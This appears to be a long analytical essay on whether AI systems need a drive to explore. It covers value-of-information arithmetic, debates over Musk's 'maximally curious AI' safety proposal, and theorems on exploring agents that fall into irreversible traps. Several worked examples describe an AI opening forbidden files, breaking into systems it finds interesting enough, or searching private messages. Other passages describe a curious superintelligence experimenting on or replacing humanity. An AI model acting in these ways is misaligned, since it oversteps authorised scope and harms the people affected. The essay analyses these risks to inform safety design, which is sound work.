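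Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training might well give an AI a drive to explore, since they expect the goals of real AIs to be messy. They think a superintelligence would most likely explore through pure calculation, but they don't consider this guaranteed. They are more confident that any drives an AI did pick up would look little like human curiosity.

### What a piece of information is worth

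The value of information has an exact definition. Suppose an agent has to choose an action, and can first pay a cost c to observe something. Writing E for the average over chance and U for how good the result is,

value of information = E[best U after observing] − best E[U] without observing − c

The first term is the average, over everything the agent might observe, of the value of the best action given that observation. The second is the value of the single action that does best on average given what the agent already knows. If no observation would change the agent's action, the first two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing. The early signal that the monkeys gave up juice to get was information of this kind, because they couldn't change the gamble.

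Now suppose an agent plays a game of several rounds, choosing between two options in each. Option A always pays 5. The agent has never tried option B, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it always pays 10 and a 0.7 chance that it always pays 0. Trying B once will show which is true.

Trying B once yields 3 on average, which is 2 less than A would yield. But there is a 0.3 chance that the agent can then get 5 extra in every later round, which adds 1.5 per round on average. Over N rounds, including the trial, the average net gain is 1.5 × (N − 1) − 2. This is a loss of 0.5 with two rounds, a gain of 1 with three and a gain of 11.5 with ten, so trying B is worthwhile only if there are at least three rounds.

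Suppose instead that the agent gives B a 0.02 chance of being good. The trial now yields 0.2 on average, so the agent gives up 4.8 by trying B, and the average gain in each later round is only 0.1. The agent breaks even at 49 rounds and comes out ahead from 50. In general, if p is the chance that B is good, the trial is worthwhile when there are more than 1/p − 1 rounds, so a one-in-a-thousand chance requires at least 1,000 rounds.

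Two agents could therefore calculate perfectly, face the same game with ten rounds left, and do opposite things because one started with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.02. This starting probability, called the prior, largely determines how much an agent explores, so knowing that an agent calculates isn't enough to predict how much it will explore.

An agent that explores by calculation also has no preference for finding things out itself. If a reliable friend offered to tell the first agent what B pays before the game started, that would be worth 3.5 more to the agent than trying B, because the trial has a 0.7 chance of wasting a round worth 5. The agent would rather be told than try B if the information is free, while someone with an exploratory drive might try B anyway.

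The formula has no term for permission, however. Suppose the answer is in a file outside the agent's authorised scope. If opening the file is quick, and c covers only time and effort, by the formula the agent should open it. The result changes only if the designer includes the breach in c or removes the action from the list of options. An agent without a drive to explore would stay out of forbidden files that are merely interesting, but it might still open forbidden files that are useful.

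### Exploring as well as possible

Yudkowsky and Soares generalize the diner's choice to a set of levers that give rewards, with too little time to pull them all. The problem is harder when the rewards are random, because the agent learns little about a lever from a single pull and has to keep deciding whether to try a disappointing one again.

In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins found an exact solution for a large class of these problems, in which the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. Suppose the agent can either take a guaranteed payment every round for the rest of the game, or start by playing one lever and switch to the payment whenever it likes. The lever's Gittins index is the payment that makes these two options equally good. Gittins proved that an agent that always pulls the lever with the highest index gets the largest possible total on average.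 The agent can work out each lever's index without considering the others, which greatly reduces the calculation.

For option B, which reveals itself in one trial, the index is 10p / (1 − g(1 − p)). Some values are:

| Chance that B is good (p) | Average game of 2 rounds (g = 0.5) | Average game of 10 rounds (g = 0.9) | Average game of 100 rounds (g = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
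| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

Option A always pays 5, so its index is 5, and the agent should try B wherever the table shows a higher index. In the top row B pays only 3 on average, yet its index can be above 9. The difference is what the agent gains from being able to stick with B if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. To an onlooker, this difference would look much like the bonus that people in Wittmann's experiment seemed to give to new pictures. But here the bonus shrinks as the game gets shorter, and it disappears once the agent knows what B pays.

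Gittins's solution holds only if pulling one lever doesn't affect the others, levers left alone don't change, and the chance of continuing stays the same. Most real exploration breaks at least the first condition. For example, a chemist who uses up a rare sample in one experiment can't use it in another.

In principle, an agent can handle such cases by planning over its own beliefs. It treats what it believes as part of its situation. For each action, it lists what it might observe, works out how each observation would change its beliefs, decides what it would do then, and continues to the end of the task. Then it picks the plan with the highest average reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because learning something useful early increases its reward later. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay by Gwern, notes that such an agent might look curious to a naive observer while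 placing no value on information for its own sake. It would also not investigate in some cases where the observer expected it to.

Almost nobody could carry this method out exactly. With two actions and two possible results for each, there are 4 possible histories after one step and about 1.1 trillion after twenty. For levers, the order of the pulls doesn't matter, so an agent can just count each lever's successes and failures, which reduces the 1.1 trillion histories to 1,771 cases. In a building or a research programme the order does matter, since opening one door changes what the agent can do next. With ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after ten steps. There are shortcuts for special cases, but nobody knows one that works in general.

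So no real agent in a rich environment explores by exact calculation, and a superintelligence wouldn't either. It would have to approximate.

### Drives as cheap approximations

One approximation would be to want information for its own sake. Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, start from the common opinion that the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is mathematically intractable, and propose that the aim of exploring should be learning itself. Their rule is to be curious when information is worth more than reward and to seek reward otherwise, and they report that it gives optimal solutions. But this changes the problem, because the agent no longer explores to get more reward. A solution that is optimal for the new problem needn't be the best one for an agent that wants information only as a means to reward.

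Psychologists have suggested that feelings partly take the place of this calculation in people. Geana, Wilson and colleagues, in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, argue that an adaptive organism should value information apart from any immediate reward, and that curiosity and boredom may signal that value. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* adds that seeking information is so basic to long-term reward that it may have acquired a value of its own, through evolution or development. On this account, a drive is something like a stored estimate of the value of exploring, formed over many generations of our ancestors, that a person can use without calculating it.

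Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly all of this. They say that "value of information" describes a role that many kinds of reasoning could fill, and they don't insist on explicit calculations. But the more kinds of reasoning they admit, the less their view rules out. If an AI gave every unfamiliar option a fixed bonus because checking each one would take too long, it would be hard to tell from its ordinary behaviour whether it had a drive to explore.

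The difference should show when the rule of thumb stops working. A calculating agent might at first prefer new pictures, as Wittmann's subjects did, but it would stop once it had good evidence that newness didn't affect the payout.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People can't estimate how likely or valuable a discovery is before anyone has thought of it. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with electric currents in glass tubes when he noticed a faint glow from a screen across the room, and by investigating it he discovered X-rays. The day before, nobody could have made either estimate for X-rays, because nobody had the idea of them. Deutsch's complaint that statistical methods need someone to come up with the hypotheses first seems to apply here too.

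But Röntgen only needed to estimate the value of looking into glows he couldn't explain, not the value of X-rays. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in a footnote, where they say that a mind with the general concept could consider more abstract questions about how likely information is to be useful later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unexplained observation in 200 is worth a thousand days of ordinary work, and that each takes a day to investigate. Then investigating all of them is worth five times as much as spending the same time on ordinary work, even though nobody can say in advance which one will matter.

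Those numbers are hard to get. An agent that had investigated a hundred such observations would have about a 60 per cent chance of having found nothing. If it found nothing and went by its own record, it would wrongly conclude that they weren't worth the time. An agent with an exploratory drive would keep going because it wouldn't be exploring for the benefits. I think this is the best argument for a drive, because it holds even for a mind that reasons well from the evidence it has.

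A calculating agent could protect itself by keeping its estimate above zero after a run of failures, or by using the record of human science as well as its own. How much it should trust either method again depends on the prior.

### Exploration learned from reward

Gwern first posted the text of *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* as a comment on Soares's essay. He agrees that a machine may not need curiosity, but he has a different account of how it would explore. He thinks nobody, including the machine, has to estimate the value of information. Training rewards whatever works, and if exploring works, the system learns to explore. He takes his slogan from *Reward is Enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton, which proposes that pursuing reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence.

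Gwern lists the conditions under which curiosity should emerge. The environment must contain things the agent can't already exploit, but not so many that nothing it learns stays useful. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of exploring. Plants never meet these conditions, and the young meet them better than the old. If any one condition is missing, curiosity isn't useful, so training won't produce it.

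Machines can avoid some of these conditions entirely. A kitten has to learn to pounce through play because it can't be given a copy of an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes. Robots could also pool all their experience, or learn from the enormous amount of existing video of humans trying unwise things.

His most striking example is a method called posterior sampling. The designers draw a different plausible theory of the world for each robot, and each robot acts on its theory without question until it succeeds or is destroyed. A shared model then learns from the result. As with the archive and the university, the process as a whole explores, and here it does so efficiently even though no single robot is curious.

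If Gwern is right, systems commonly explore out of trained habit rather than from a drive or a calculation. That habit could become the kind of messy drive that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for, since a system rewarded in training for trying new things might keep trying them even where it gained nothing. Gwern's account doesn't fully explain how the habit begins. Training can strengthen exploring only after exploring has led to some reward, so it has little to strengthen if the reward is far away and the system rarely stumbles on it.

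### A drive that fades

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a curiosity drive fills this gap. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The first, which makes up over 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, starts out producing useless signals and learns during life. The second, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, has built-in circuits that reward the learning part for some things and discourage it from others. He calls the sources of these rewards innate drives.

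Byrnes thinks a future AGI could do without most human drives. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and yet understood the world, so he concludes that intelligence doesn't require those instincts. He tentatively considers curiosity necessary, because a system that knows nothing about the world or itself can't work out what would be worth learning and needs something to push it in the right direction.

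Byrnes says designers could probably turn off an AGI's drive to explore once it knows a great deal. He imagines such an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell. It would look for new information and surprises because it had learned from experience that this helps with inventing things.

This answers the commenter's objection about how a system becomes clever enough to plan its curiosity. It doesn't affect most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about a mind that is already superintelligent. But it applies most clearly to systems that start from nothing. A language model begins by learning from human text, which contains the results of much human exploration, so it may need much less of a drive to explore.

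Curiosity might not lead a system to study useful things, either. Byrnes worries that a system with only a curiosity drive would spend eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in Rule 110, a very simple computer program that produces endlessly complicated output. He expects designers would also have to direct its attention to things like people, language and technology, as the brainstem seems to direct a newborn's attention to faces.

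Engineers can already adjust the amount of curiosity in small systems. MIT News described a 2022 algorithm that raises an agent's curiosity when the agent needs more and suppresses it when the environment gives enough guidance. Across more than 60 video games, the algorithm did well on both hard and easy exploration tasks, while earlier algorithms had managed only one kind. This shows that a designer can turn down the reward for curiosity without hurting game performance. But if a more capable system had come to want new things for their own sake, it might go on wanting them after the reward was turned off, until further training changed that.

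### When calculated exploration stops

An agent that explores only by calculation will stop when it expects too little gain from exploring further. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. It might use up one whole galaxy in its first million years trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice, until the expected gain from another recipe was negligible. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time.

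It would know that a human would find this boring, and it wouldn't care. It would already have investigated every technology with the slightest chance of improving its cheesecake. It would decide how much to explore by the same arithmetic as in the game with two options. An agent with a billion rounds ahead of it should try an option that has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being good, if a single trial will show whether it is. So it could explore far more than any human has, and for far longer, before stopping.

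By Hughes and colleagues' definition, the cheesecake eater is open-ended only for a time, since an observer would eventually see the same item over and over. If open-ended intelligence means making discoveries for as long as they are useful, calculation could be enough. If it means making them forever, the agent needs a reason to continue once discoveries no longer serve its other aims. An exploratory drive would be such a reason, but so would a goal that can never be completed. An AI that wanted to prove as many different theorems as possible would always need new mathematics, whether or not it liked novelty.

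A short game can test whether an agent explores by calculation or from a drive to explore. A calculating agent that knows it is in the last round will take whichever option has the best average payout. Wilson and colleagues found that people explore less as the end approaches, which suggests that they are calculating to some extent. An agent that understood the game and still gave up reward in the last round to try something new would be showing an exploratory drive.

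## The view that a curious AI would be a safer one

Elon Musk wants designers to give AI an exploratory drive because he thinks it would protect people. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he still called those qualities the most important thing for AI safety.

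### Musk's argument

Musk assumes people will lose control of AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if machines had a million times more intelligence than people, it would be foolish to think people could stay in charge. People could still try to give the machines good values, but Musk is reluctant to program a moral code because "you have to ask whose morality", as he put it in remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He wants AI to have the single goal of understanding the universe, which he thinks would give even an uncontrollable AI a reason to keep people around.

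An AI with this goal would be curious about everything, including what humanity does next. Musk says that Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which has "a bunch of rocks". He argues that killing everyone would give the AI enough material for a few more robots, much like the ones it already had, but it would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He repeated the argument on Walter Isaacson's podcast in October 2026. In Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that a curious AI would see human civilization as a valuable specimen, with far more to study than a dead universe.

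The argument is stronger if it rests on the value of information rather than the comparison with rocks. Killing humanity is irreversible, and an AI can't be sure beforehand that it has nothing left to learn from us. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it would give up almost nothing by leaving one planet alone. A small doubt about whether it had finished learning from us might therefore be enough for it to spare us, even if it didn't find humans fascinating.

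Musk told Patel that whether this works is a matter of probability, and that trying is better than not trying.

His company, now called SpaceXAI, words the goal slightly differently. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes a mission to build systems that can "help humanity understand". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that humans have to exist for humans to understand the universe, but not for some other mind to understand it. The company's wording is therefore safer than Musk's argument, though it doesn't specify how many humans must understand the universe or how they should live.

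### How long the interest would last

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on artificial curiosity, has also predicted that curious machines would take an interest in life. The Hindu gave his view in a 2017 headline, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. According to the notes for a later interview listed on VoiceRank, he expects AIs that do science to be fascinated by their own origins and so to want to protect life.

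But Schmidhuber doesn't expect the fascination to last. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anybody does with things they understand, and that in the long run they will learn most from other AIs. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares our position to that of ants. He says people aren't very interested in ants but don't kill them for being less clever, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

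By then, the AI's indifference protects us rather than its curiosity. Human indifference may be enough for ants to survive as a species, but builders regularly pour concrete over anthills.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses rats to make the same objection. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. After they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

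The objection is strongest against an AI that wants to learn as much as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would learn 64 units in the first century by leaving humanity alone and half as much in each century after that, while it would learn 1 unit per century from the best other use of the Earth. The two are equal in the seventh century, and from the eighth the AI learns more by replacing us. The doubt that helped Musk's argument also shrinks over that time.

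Musk's argument works only if people stay unpredictable to a mind that, by his own comparison, would exceed ours at least as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's. He could answer that humanity keeps changing and so will keep producing surprises. That is true for a human observer, but a superintelligence watching us would be more like the DeepMind group's alien, which understood every new aircraft and was surprised by none of them.

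### Whether interest implies care

Alexander's shortest objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Even while an AI is interested in people, it might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might keep people in tanks and poke them.

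When Patel remarked that humans are trying to understand the universe without expanding the range of chimpanzees, Musk replied that we have made protected zones for them. Those zones show that curiosity and care can go together, but not that curiosity produces care. The people who campaigned for them cared about chimpanzees, while other people put chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity. A person can study an animal for years without caring about it.

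A curious AI might have reason both to watch people, as Musk imagines, and to experiment on them. If it wanted to know how humanity develops on its own, interfering would change the result, just as a naturalist's visible presence changes how birds behave. But observation often can't separate causes. If religious people turn out to be happier, religion may have made them happy, or happy people may be more likely to join. Randomly assigning people to religions would settle the question. Human researchers don't do this because they think it would be wrong and because other people would stop them. An AI motivated only by curiosity wouldn't have the moral objection, and if nobody could control it, people couldn't stop it.

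Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. He thinks an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. This argument is less certain than his point about experiments. If people are as rich a subject as Musk believes, crude simulations would leave out whatever makes them worth studying, and the AI would need either real people or very detailed copies. But detailed copies might be able to suffer, and the original humans would still be an obstacle to the AI.

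### Whether humans are the best use of the matter

Patel mainly objected that humans needn't be the most interesting thing an AI could make from the atoms on Earth. Musk said that we are "more interesting than rocks", and that large numbers of identical robots would add little. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about variety could make the robots different from each other. Alexander makes the same point by suggesting that, after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI might start to find the idea of intelligent lizard-people attractive.

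This objection succeeds against an AI that maximizes interest, because such an AI would compare humanity with everything else it could build, and rocks are the least interesting alternative. The objection is weaker if the AI wants one of everything. Musk told Patel that an AI would need scope as well as scale, meaning many kinds of intelligence and not just a lot of it. With unlimited space, an AI that wanted this variety would keep some humans even after it built something more interesting, but it would need only a few.

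A curious AI might also be interested in the wrong things about us. Alexander imagines an AI that finds the formation of fingerprints endlessly complex and human food culture dull, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds people sludge. The example is silly, but the goal of understanding the universe gives an AI no reason to favour music or friendship over fingerprints. Musk's argument depends on the unstated assumption that an AI would rank them roughly as we do.

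### Whether anyone could build it

Alexander also argues that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune may want what Musk wants, or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty.

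It is easy to define curiosity badly. Suppose an AI faces ten covered coins and wants as little as possible to remain unknown. It can uncover four coins and melt the other six, leaving nothing unknown. If the designer instead rewards it for the number of facts it learns, it gains nothing by melting coins, but it can flip one coin forever and learn a new fact each time.

The DeepMind group's definition excludes both endless coin flips and the noisy television. If training could reliably instil a goal based on that definition, it would also address Alexander's worry that an AI might replace people with random noise. But an AI with that goal could still spend eternity on Byrnes's Rule 110, which contains no people, because each of these fixes removes one bad outcome without mentioning humans.

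Alexander accepts that every AI developer has this problem, but he gives four reasons why it would be worse for Musk:

- **Practice.** Companies can use an obedient AI for office work and correct its faults before it becomes powerful, while a maximally curious one wouldn't be much use in an office. SpaceXAI has avoided this by selling an assistant, Grok, which it describes as designed to maximize truth and objectivity. But good behaviour by an assistant is weak evidence about a far more capable system that wants only to understand the universe.
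- **Help with safety research.** Developers hope to have a slightly superhuman AI work on the problem of giving later ones the right goals. A curious AI might prefer insects. This seems right, unless the designer also rewards it for doing what people ask, in which case curiosity is no longer its only aim.
- **Near misses.** Alexander thinks the goals closest to good curiosity are unusually bad, since one of them is a taste for vivisection. He calls this speculative, and it is. An AI that was meant to be kind and came out slightly wrong could also do terrible things.
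- **Reversal.** If Musk built an obedient AI, he could order it to be curious and then order it to stop. If he built a curious one, he couldn't take it back. Musk would say that nobody can give orders to a superintelligence anyway. That may be so in the end, but designers will probably notice their early mistakes while the machines still obey, and that is when they would need the order to work.

Musk opposes the alternative, training an AI to be good, because he fears that such an AI could flip and become its exact opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after a villain in the Super Mario games. Alexander replied in 2023 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis and it had not started praising them, though one chatbot isn't much evidence. His better reply is that if goals can flip, curiosity can too, which would produce an AI that prefers dull things like moon dust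 to interesting ones like cities.

The truth-seeking half of the proposal has a different gap, which is that physical tests can show whether an AI has found the truth but not whether it will tell people the truth. Musk told Patel that physics is the one thing an AI can't fool, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel answered that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. He said that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, and that this was no reason to want them to have more power. Musk replied that a scientist trapped in a bad system will do physics inside it, which seems to concede Patel's point.

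### Curiosity alongside other values

Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but one that "just can't be the whole alignment strategy". That suggests a more modest proposal, in which curiosity is one trait of an AI's character and other values limit what the AI does to satisfy it.

Musk often seems to hold this view himself. He told The Economist that AI should care about humanity and want us to be happy, and that competing companies should have a week or two to test each new frontier model for dangers before its release. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes a December 2026 interview with Tablet in which he said that people should try to give AI the values of freedom of action and freedom of thought. Huxiu reports from the same interview that an AI's objective could be to maximize all humans' overall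 freedom of action.

An AI with that objective couldn't keep people in tanks, however interesting they were there. But its concern for freedom would then protect them by restraining its curiosity. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), Musk also told Tablet that humans are worth keeping because they are resilient and could serve as a safeguard if digital minds proved fragile. This reason doesn't depend on curiosity either, and it would hold only until the machines had built a better backup.

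How well an AI's other values limit its curiosity depends on how the designer combines them. Suppose the AI adds up the points for and against each action, and entering a forbidden system subtracts 10 points. It will leave alone a system worth 3 points of interest but break into one worth 12, and it will find more systems worth 12 as it becomes more capable. If every action must instead stay within the AI's authorised scope, the amount of interest makes no difference. Both designs could look like a curious AI with good values until the AI found a forbidden system that was interesting enough.

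### Asking questions and finding faults

Seeking information can also be a safety measure in ordinary tasks that don't involve superintelligence. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to delete the old photos from a shared drive, and the agent isn't sure which of two folders she means. Deleting the right one gains her 10 units of value, deleting the wrong one loses her 100, and being interrupted by a question loses her 1. If the agent is 80 per cent sure and goes ahead, the average result is a loss of 12, while asking first gives a gain of 9. Even at 99 per cent, going ahead gives an average gain of 8.9, so asking is still slightly better.

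An agent that asks will therefore overstep less often, provided that it notices its uncertainty and gives proper weight to the harm. It could do both without any curiosity or exploratory drive. A curious agent might also look for the answer without asking. For example, it might search the woman's private messages to resolve its doubt about the photos, which would cross another boundary of permission.

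Curiosity can also help people find faults in an AI before they release it. A company might train a second program, the tester, to write prompts that get unsafe answers out of the first. If the company rewards only success, the tester can collect rewards by finding one prompt that works and rewording it, so a thousand successes might reveal a single flaw. An added reward for prompts unlike the earlier ones pushes the tester to search more widely, much as novelty search got Lehman and Stanley's robots out of the dead end. The company still has to reward success, or the tester could drift into harmless nonsense, as the robots wandered off through the gap in the wall.

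In this arrangement, the tester has the intrinsic reward, and the system it tests doesn't need one. The company can keep the tester on its own computers and switch it off when testing ends.

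## The view that exploratory drives should be left out

A company could give an exploratory drive to its tester and to nothing else it builds. People who favour leaving the drive out mostly accept that a capable AI has to investigate things, but they object to one that wants to investigate for its own sake or never stops. They have three independent arguments. First, a drive to explore can compete with the motive to help people. Second, an agent that keeps trying everything eventually does something it can't undo. Third, science may not need a machine that acts if one that only answers questions can do enough of the work.

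### A helper that also wants to know

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably necessary early in training, but that a finished AI would be safer without one. He imagines himself in a burning house with an AI that could rescue him. The AI cares about his welfare but is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire, so it feels torn. He would prefer a rescuer without that curiosity.

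Someone objected that a rescuer needs curiosity to notice all its options, such as a fire hose in the corner. Byrnes answered that an AI that wanted him to live would look for a fire hose anyway, because looking for one helps. He compared this to chess, where AlphaZero plays very well without a built-in preference for keeping its queen, since it can learn the consequences of losing it.

Most conflicts will be much less stark than the fire. Suppose an AI adds a bonus for interest to its estimate of how much each action would help, and a woman asks it to speed up her website. The standard repair would be worth 10 to her. Exploring an odd corner of the database would be worth 8, but an interest bonus of 3 raises its score to 11. The AI therefore explores the database, even though it expects this to help her less. Such a bonus either has no effect on the AI's choice, in which case the designer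 could have left it out, or leads the AI to choose an action that it expects to help less or, at best, equally.

But the AI's estimate may be wrong. The odd part of the database might contain a fault that would crash the site next month. An agent that relies on its own past results can underrate such unlikely but valuable finds. If the AI does, an added reward for exploring what is interesting could make it more helpful on average.

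This is a good reply for research and repairs, but the bonus rewards anything interesting, including watching a man burn. A designer who suspects that the AI underrates long shots could instead raise its estimate of how much they help the user. That would also send the AI into the database, but it would add no incentive to watch the man in the burning house, because watching doesn't help him. The practical advantage of the drive is that a program can measure novelty more easily than helpfulness.

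### What happens to an agent that tries everything

A trap is a state from which an agent can't recover, such as its own destruction or an irreversible harm. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes there are no traps, so a learner can always get back to where it was. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out what can happen without that assumption.

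One of them wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal. An agent that is certain to learn the best way to behave, whatever world it is in, can't leave such questions unsettled. Their theorem makes this precise, under the following assumptions:

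- At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nothing ever resets.
- The agent's value at any moment is the average reward it can expect from then on, with weights on future steps that have a finite total. Value therefore also lies between 0 and 1.
- The possible environments are all those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
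- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every one of those environments, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the highest value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero.
- In the environment the agent is actually in, its value doesn't keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption, because it rules out near-perfect rewards for ever.

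It follows that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring forever, and a fixed plan started in that situation would cause the event within a set number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability. If the agent's destruction stays accessible, it will happen. If it becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

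They also prove a weaker version for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time. For these agents, either the event happens or the share of steps at which it is accessible falls to zero.

The proof does not require the event to be destructive. It could be deleting a hospital's records or opening a folder of private emails. So an agent with this guarantee will eventually cross every permission boundary it remains able to cross.

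The first step of the proof is that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it jumps off a low roof nine times and never again, though it keeps passing the roof. Now imagine an environment identical to the real one until the tenth jump, after which every reward is perfect. A program could calculate that environment too, so the guarantee covers it. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without jumping a tenth time, so in the imaginary one it keeps turning down a perfect future. By the No Heaven Assumption, what it has instead stays clearly worse, so the gap between the two doesn't shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore jump a tenth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later jump.

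If an agent has at least a probability ε of being destroyed each time it tries something dangerous, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

A simpler agent with invented numbers illustrates this last step. Suppose it explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of ruining it. Its chance of surviving T steps is (1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/T). The table compares this agent with one that explores with probability 1/t², and gives the average number of explorations for an agent that escapes ruin.

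| Steps | Explorations at 1/t | Survival at 1/t | Explorations at 1/t² | Survival at 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 94.9% | 1.6 | 98.4% |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 86.6% | 1.6 | 98.4% |
| 1 trillion | 28.2 | 75.4% | 1.6 | 98.4% |

The first agent has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million steps, but that chance tends to zero as the steps continue, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The second has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever, but it explores fewer than two times on average over all its steps, including once at the first step.

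Even the first agent explores too little to have the guarantee. Suppose that something important can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average it explores at only one of them. Cohen and colleagues note that exploration rules of this kind can miss such rare events.

### How much the theorem rules out

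An event that happens with probability 1 may still take a very long time to happen. In the example, the first agent's chance of survival falls to a half only after about 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than a thousand times the present age of the universe. If the danger were greater, with each exploration carrying a 10 per cent risk, the agent would have less than a one-in-four chance of surviving a million steps.

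A more important reply is that a sensible agent has no reason to want the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that calculates over every computable environment, doesn't have it and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though there is an even chance that the change never comes. Each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before.

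At first, trying the second option once raises the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries the option at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that it will ever yield one is then 1 in 103, and another try would bring the agent's value below 0.46. So the agent stops trying it for good, even if the option was about to start yielding rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. An agent that explores only when the expected gain justifies it behaves this way.

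The theorem isn't specifically about exploratory drives, either. One agent with the weaker guarantee uses posterior sampling, the method Gwern described for his robots, and doesn't seek novelty. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain enough information, which is much closer to an exploratory drive. All three end up destroyed or incapacitated because they never stop exploring. So the theorem counts against an exploratory drive that overrides caution indefinitely. A milder drive that yielded to caution could avoid this result.

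"Incapacitated" also covers some outcomes that a designer might want. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge danger for herself. An AI agent that could reach only a test copy of a database could not destroy the real one, and it could still do useful work. However, Cohen and colleagues think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it had no way left to destroy itself.

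### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let a mentor, who could be a human, choose the next action. They tested it in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where some squares gave rewards and others were traps that permanently deducted 30 points a step. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than the three agents that explored for themselves, which eventually fell into traps. It let the mentor choose on about 7 per cent of steps.

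Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it could still enter a trap by mistake while pursuing reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent to deal with this. It keeps a list of theories about how the world works, with a probability for each. The designers choose a level of pessimism, say 95 per cent. At each step, the agent takes its most probable theories until their combined probability exceeds that level, then follows the plan whose worst result under any of those theories is best.

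Suppose an agent's routine reliably earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and it has never pressed a particular button. It assigns a 97 per cent chance to the theory that pressing the button would earn 0.9 per step from then on, and a 3 per cent chance to the theory that it would earn nothing ever again. An agent that maximised its average reward would press the button, since 0.97 × 0.9 is about 0.87. A 95 per cent pessimist would press it too, because the hopeful theory alone passes 95 per cent and the agent can ignore the other. A 99 per cent pessimist has to consider both theories and act on the worse one, so it keeps to its routine.

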